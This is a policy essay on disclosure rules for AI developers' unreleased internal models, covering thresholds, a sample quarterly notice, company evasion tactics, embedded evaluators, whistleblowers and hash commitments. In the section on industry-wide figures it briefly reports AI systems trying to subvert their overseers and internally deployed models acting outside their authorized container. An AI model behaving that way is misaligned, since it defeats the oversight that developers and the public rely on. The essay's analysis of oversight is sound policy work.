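The EU's AI Act lists the kinds of system that belong in its register, so officials can compare the register with the software a police force uses. A register of internal models would also need definitions, but these are harder to write because a model keeps changing during training and staff may start using it gradually. Somebody would also have to notice if a company with a secret model reported that it had none.

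### What counts as a model

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout its training. One training run can produce hundreds of them, and engineers train some further, for example to write better code. If a disclosure rule counted every checkpoint as a model, a public notice would be a long list of near-duplicates. But if developers could decide which checkpoints were "the same model", they could hide a much stronger one by giving it an old name.

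Lawmakers could treat all versions from the same initial training run as one model until a version outperforms the last reported one by a stated margin. The developer would then have to report that version as a new model, regardless of its name.

The rule also needs a threshold. California and New York use computing power, which a developer can record easily and knows before training ends. But if a developer's public models are already above the threshold, a new model above it may be no better than they are. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's outputs and get much of the larger model's ability with far less computing power.

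A capability threshold, such as 5 points above the developer's best public model on an agreed index, is closer to what people want to know, but the score depends on how the developer runs the test. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that a model with better software around it can outperform a stronger model, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A developer could therefore keep its score low by testing the model without the tools its engineers use every day.

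Using both thresholds would probably be best. A developer would have to test every model above a fairly low computing threshold, with the tools its staff use, and report those that reached the score threshold.

### When testing becomes use

Apollo's primer and Kwon and Casper both define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". On a strict reading, Mythos Preview stopped being an internal deployment in April 2026, when Anthropic gave several dozen outside organisations access, although the public still couldn't use it. A developer could avoid a rule that used this definition by giving just one outside customer access.

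In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Jacob Charnock and three colleagues reject the definition. Their definition covers any model that does "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as AI research, producing training data, evaluating other models and maintaining core systems. It includes models the developer also sells, because public models can sabotage research too. Charnock and his colleagues suggest the term "unreleased models" for those available only, or almost only, to the developer.

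Their definition makes sense for a safety rule, but it covers many models whose existence is publicly known and could miss some secret ones. It would not cover a model that staff use only to prove theorems or look for weaknesses in encryption, because those aren't privileged tasks. Yet models doing this kind of work led to some of the most striking announcements of 2026. Charnock and colleagues reply that an unreleased model used inside a company will very likely do privileged tasks as well. That is probably right for a general-purpose model, but less certain for a specialised one.

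A rule requiring developers to disclose that secret models exist should therefore cover every unreleased model that staff use for real work, and it should count a model as released only when ordinary customers can get it. The developer could then say separately whether the model does privileged tasks.

The rule also has to define the day a model starts real work. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview for misbehaviour before most staff could use it, so the start was fairly clear in that case. A general rule could use the day the company first keeps something the model made, such as code that goes into its own systems. Software teams already log who or what wrote each change, so an auditor could check the date. An auditor would find it much harder to check when use became "extensive", a word in the state laws that nobody has defined.

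### What developers could report

Charnock and colleagues sort the information developers should disclose into four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The table shows some of their examples and whether each reveals existence or content.

| Category | Example | Existence or content | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Broadly, how internal models differ from public ones | Existence, if the answer is only that one is much stronger; otherwise content | The public |
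| Capabilities | Whether an internal model belongs to the same family as a public one | Content | Regulators and auditors first, the public after a short delay |
| Capabilities | Scores on a few public benchmarks | Content | The public |
| Usage | The kinds of task the models do | Existence of that kind of use | The public, in general terms |
| Usage | How long models work without a person steering them | Content | Regulators and auditors for the details |
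| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors models and tests its safeguards | Content | The public in general terms; regulators and auditors for the details |
| Governance | Which uses the company bans, and who has access | Content | The same |

Developers would report benchmark scores every 90 days, or sooner if they made a major update to an internal model. They would also file the whole report every 90 days, or sooner if they significantly changed how they use their models. The paper leaves the definition of "significant" to others, and acknowledges that frequent triggers could lead companies to rush their reports. According to the paper, most of the cost would probably come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models. This seems a reasonable requirement, since a company without such a list could hardly know what it was running.

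Nearly everything on the list concerns content rather than existence. The paper prioritises four items: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. Only the comparison with public models comes close to existence disclosure. The authors considered asking how many internal deployments were active and how long each had lasted, but decided this mattered less than what the models do and who watches them.

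That ranking works for a regulator who already knows the model exists, but less well for the public. A company could truthfully write that it monitors all its internal models and that experts review 80% of changes, and readers would still not know whether any of those models was more capable than the one they could buy. The start date also matters more to outsiders than the paper suggests, because it shows whether they have been unaware of a model for a week or half a year.

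### Figures for the whole industry

Some facts are too sensitive to publish for one company but might be safe as a total for several. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 ways to measure how far AI is taking over AI research and what this does to human oversight. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide figures, and name four promising candidates:

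- how far companies use AI to make high-stakes decisions
- how often an AI system tries to subvert the people or controls overseeing it
- how companies divide their computing power between activities
- how much of their research spending goes on capital, such as computers, and not on staff

A total for subversion incidents would provide information that a member of Congress has already sought. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic about several security incidents involving its models. In a follow-up letter, he complained that the company had not said how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its "authorized container", the closed computing environment meant to hold it (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). A company might be more willing to give that number if it were published only as part of a total.

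Combining companies' figures into a total provides less confidentiality when one company is much larger than the others. If one developer spends $8 billion of its $10 billion research budget on capital and another spends $1 billion of $2 billion, the combined share is 75%, close to the larger company's 80%. An incident total can also rise because companies have started looking harder for incidents. Chan and colleagues therefore want people to read the measures together. If companies let AI make more high-stakes decisions while people find more defects in its work, that is more worrying than either change alone.

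These figures would show that a kind of activity exists somewhere in the industry, but not that any company has a particular secret model. Disclosing that requires a notice from each developer.

### A one-page notice

Developers can acknowledge a model without naming it. For example, Anthropic disclosed an internal model that it had no plans to release and called it only "Model 2", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

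The notice below is for an invented developer, Ferndale. Its staff have used Model A for coding and research since May 4, 2027. Since January 12, a dozen of them have also used Model B, which Ferndale trained separately to find security flaws. Ferndale also has a classified contract with an intelligence agency. The threshold is 5 points above the developer's best public model.

| Question | Public answer | What overseers also receive |
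|---|---|---|
| What period does this cover? | April 1 to June 30, 2027 (published July 30) | The same |
| Did staff use an unreleased model above the threshold at any time? | Yes, at least one | Model A and Model B, with start dates |
| Did they start using a new one in this period? | Yes | Model A |
| What was the largest gap? | 5 to 10 points | 8 points for A, 6 for B |
| What work did the models do? | Coding, AI research and security testing | Which systems they could change, and how long they worked unsupervised |
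| Did you test each one for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour before use? | Not in every case | A: yes. B: 11 days late |
| Do you have a government contract or order that is not public? | Yes, at least one contract for intelligence work | The text, sent to the congressional intelligence committees |
| Did any limit on the government's use change? | No | The limits |
| What did you leave out, and why? | Names, scores, exact dates and the agency, which could help rivals or spies | Nothing |
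| Who is responsible for these answers? | The chief executive, who signs | The same, with a full inventory |

A developer with no such model would have to answer "no", since a range that included zero would hide whether it had any. The line about new models is needed because Model B would already have appeared in April's notice. Without it, readers in July would see that the work had grown to include coding and AI research, but couldn't tell whether Ferndale had started using another model or had given Model B more to do.

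The notice gives a journalist or legislator a specific question to pursue, such as why Ferndale didn't test one of its models in time. It does little to help a rival copy either model. Its weakest point is the delay, because Ferndale would have been using Model A for 87 days by July 30.

Congress would have to expressly allow companies to fill in the line about contracts, because a company that admits to a classified contract may be breaking the law. Congress couldn't let agencies forbid the answer case by case, because a blank line would then reveal that the contract exists.

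### Ways round the notice

Some proposals would require disclosure only after staff have used a model for a set period, such as 30 days. Ferndale could avoid such a rule by retraining Model A every week and giving each version a new name, so that no version reached 30 days. Grouping versions by their original training run prevents this, because the days of use then add up across versions.

Ferndale could also try to stay just below the threshold, and this can matter a lot. Brinsa recounts, for example, that the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the speed-up of the company's research at less than twofold, without revealing how close to twofold it was. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose that wording to mislead.

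Noisy tests make it easier to get under the 5-point threshold. Suppose a model's true lead is 6 points and each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. About one test in four will then give a score below 5. If Ferndale runs the test four times and reports the lowest result, the chance of a score below 5 rises to almost 70%. The rule could require developers to report the average of every test they run. It could also make them publish smaller leads, in bands such as 0 to 3 and 3 to 5 points, so that they would gain less by getting just under the threshold.

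A company could also use timing to avoid disclosure. If the notice described only the last day of the quarter, Ferndale could switch Model A off that morning and leave it out of the notice. The words "at any time" prevent this. One example from Charnock and colleagues has the same problem. They suggest reporting what share of a company's internal computing for running models goes to its internal models, averaged over the month before publication. If the true share was 60% for two months and 15% in the last, and total use was steady, the company would report 15%, although the average for the quarter was 45%.

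A developer could reduce the final gap it reports by releasing a stronger public model just before the quarter ends. It would still have to report the largest gap of the period, but people might no longer care about it. This trick is fairly harmless, because the public gets the better model.

### Evaluators inside the company

None of these precautions would help if Ferndale falsely answered "no" to everything. A regulator who saw only the notice would have no reason to doubt it, though someone working inside the company might.

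In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

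The company compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But bank examiners have legal authority, while METR is there by invitation. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers "No", arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

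METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and this counts in its favour. Finances are more of a concern with Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic has also chosen as an evaluator. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It also admits that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. By December 15, it aims to publish a proposal on how governments could support such evaluators.

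Gyges's objections matter most when an evaluator has to judge whether a model is safe enough, because friendship or dependence can affect that judgement without anyone noticing. Checking a notice requires less judgement. If six people use Ferndale's internal tools every day and see Model A in the menu, they know an answer of "no" is false. They need the freedom to say so more than the power to punish anyone.

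Current arrangements don't clearly leave evaluators free to say whether a company's notice is true. The existence of an unreleased model could count as sensitive information, and the company would decide whether it did. A law could solve this by forbidding any redaction of an evaluator's statement on whether a notice is true. It should also require evaluators to announce when their access ends. For its first cross-company risk report, METR offered developers a "silent exit option", which may have been necessary to get them to take part in a pilot. If evaluators left silently under a disclosure law, the public could not tell whether a company had passed its check or stopped it.

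An evaluator can also miss a model that the company hides on purpose. After reviewing an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR conceded that it had taken many of the company's claims on trust and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. Six people with logins would do better, but a company can still leave a model off the list of those they can access.

### The White House accord

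Alongside METR's access, Anthropic cites another commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed it on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: companies should have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them.

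The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it reaches models that a company never releases. It would also make it harder for Ferndale to give a false notice, because the company would have to deceive its own checking team, the auditor and the board committee, or persuade them to keep quiet. But the reports go to the company's own directors, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

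The signatories accepted that turning these measures into law might eventually make sense. If Congress did so, it could require the outside auditor to tell a regulator about an internal model that the company had failed to report, which would give the accord some use as a check on disclosure.

### Employees who speak up

Employees are the people most likely to know that a notice is false, because hundreds of them may use the model every day. Whether they speak up depends partly on what has happened to others who did.

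On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". Balesni had earlier helped write Apollo's primer on internal deployment. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

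The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and answered that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because that depends on what the researchers shared and what permission they had, both of which are confidential. A company needs to be able to dismiss someone who gives away model weights or a customer's data. But the effect on other employees may be similar whichever account is true. Someone at Ferndale who spotted the false notice would have to guess whether mentioning Model A to an evaluator counted as cooperation or a leak.

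A disclosure law could remove that doubt by letting any employee tell the regulator or an approved evaluator that a notice is false, as long as the employee disclosed no more than was needed to report it. This protection suits an existence rule well, because reporting that a model is missing from the list reveals hardly anything a rival could use. California's protections for AI employees cover reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but don't expressly mention private evaluators. They also apply mainly to staff whose job is to deal with serious safety risks, although an ordinary engineer is just as likely to know that a model exists.

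### What a false answer should cost

A fine deters a company from lying only if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught is more than the company gains from the lie. If hiding Model A is worth $20 million to Ferndale and the chance of discovery is 10%, the fine has to be more than $200 million. If the chance is 50%, it has to be more than $40 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too low in either case, unless a court found many violations.

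Making executives personally responsible may work better. Since 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs of companies listed in the United States have had to certify their companies' financial reports, and willfully certifying a false one can bring up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors seldom use the harshest penalties, but an executive who has to sign will usually want to see evidence first. Ferndale's chief executive would probably ask somebody to check the inventory, which would also make an innocent mistake less likely.

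The penalty should apply to deliberate or careless falsehoods, not to reasonable disagreements about whether a model leads by 4.9 points or 5.1. Enforcing it also requires clear definitions, since a prosecutor can hardly prove that a company lied about its models without an agreed definition of a model.

### Proving later what a developer had

A hash commitment lets a developer keep its inventory secret now and still prove in three years that it wasn't lying. It uses the same kind of fingerprint that Anthropic published for the software flaws it found with Mythos Preview.

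1. Ferndale writes a record, m, that lists its internal models on June 30, 2027.
2. It generates a long random number, r, and keeps it secret.
3. It puts r and m together, runs them through a hash function such as SHA-256, and publishes the result: c = H(r, m). This is a string of 64 letters and digits.
4. In 2030, it reveals r and m. Anyone can run the function again and check that the result is c.

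If Ferndale changes even one letter of the record, it gets a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second record that produces the same string. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 don't seem to affect this, since outsiders' best guess is that they concern elliptic curves, which hash functions like SHA-256 don't use.

The random number stops people from guessing the record's contents. If the record contained only the number of secret models, a rival could hash "0", "1", "2" and so on until one matched. With a random number of 256 binary digits in front, the rival would have too many combinations to try.

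Someone other than Ferndale has to supply the date. Ferndale could later alter a page on its own website, so it should file the string with the regulator or publish it somewhere it can't edit. The date proves that the record existed by then, but Ferndale may have written it earlier.

A commitment also can't prove that the record is true, because Ferndale can hash a false inventory as easily as an accurate one. It could also file two strings, one for a record that lists both models and one for a record that lists neither, and in 2030 open whichever was more convenient. The regulator can prevent the double filing by accepting only one numbered string from each developer every quarter. The law would also need to set a deadline for opening it, or Ferndale could say that it had lost the random number.

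The most serious gap is that a commitment can't prove that the record is complete. If Ferndale omits Model B, the record will still match its hash in 2030. But the commitment does stop Ferndale from changing its account later. If Model B comes to light in 2029, Ferndale can't claim that it had listed the model all along, and an investigator can compare the record with emails and computer logs from the same week.

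To find an omission, someone has to compare the inventory with something the developer can't easily leave out. Computing power is the best candidate. An auditor could add up the computing Ferndale's chips did during the quarter and check whether its declared models accounted for the total. Chan and colleagues think outsiders could also estimate from public sources how companies use their computing power, which would give the auditor a rough independent check.

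A large training run would be hard to hide this way. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what a leading chip from 2023 could sustain, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 chips for 90 days. But Ferndale could make a much stronger internal version of a public model with a small fraction of that computation, and the extra training might look like ordinary experiments in the logs. The auditor would then probably need an employee to point out the training.
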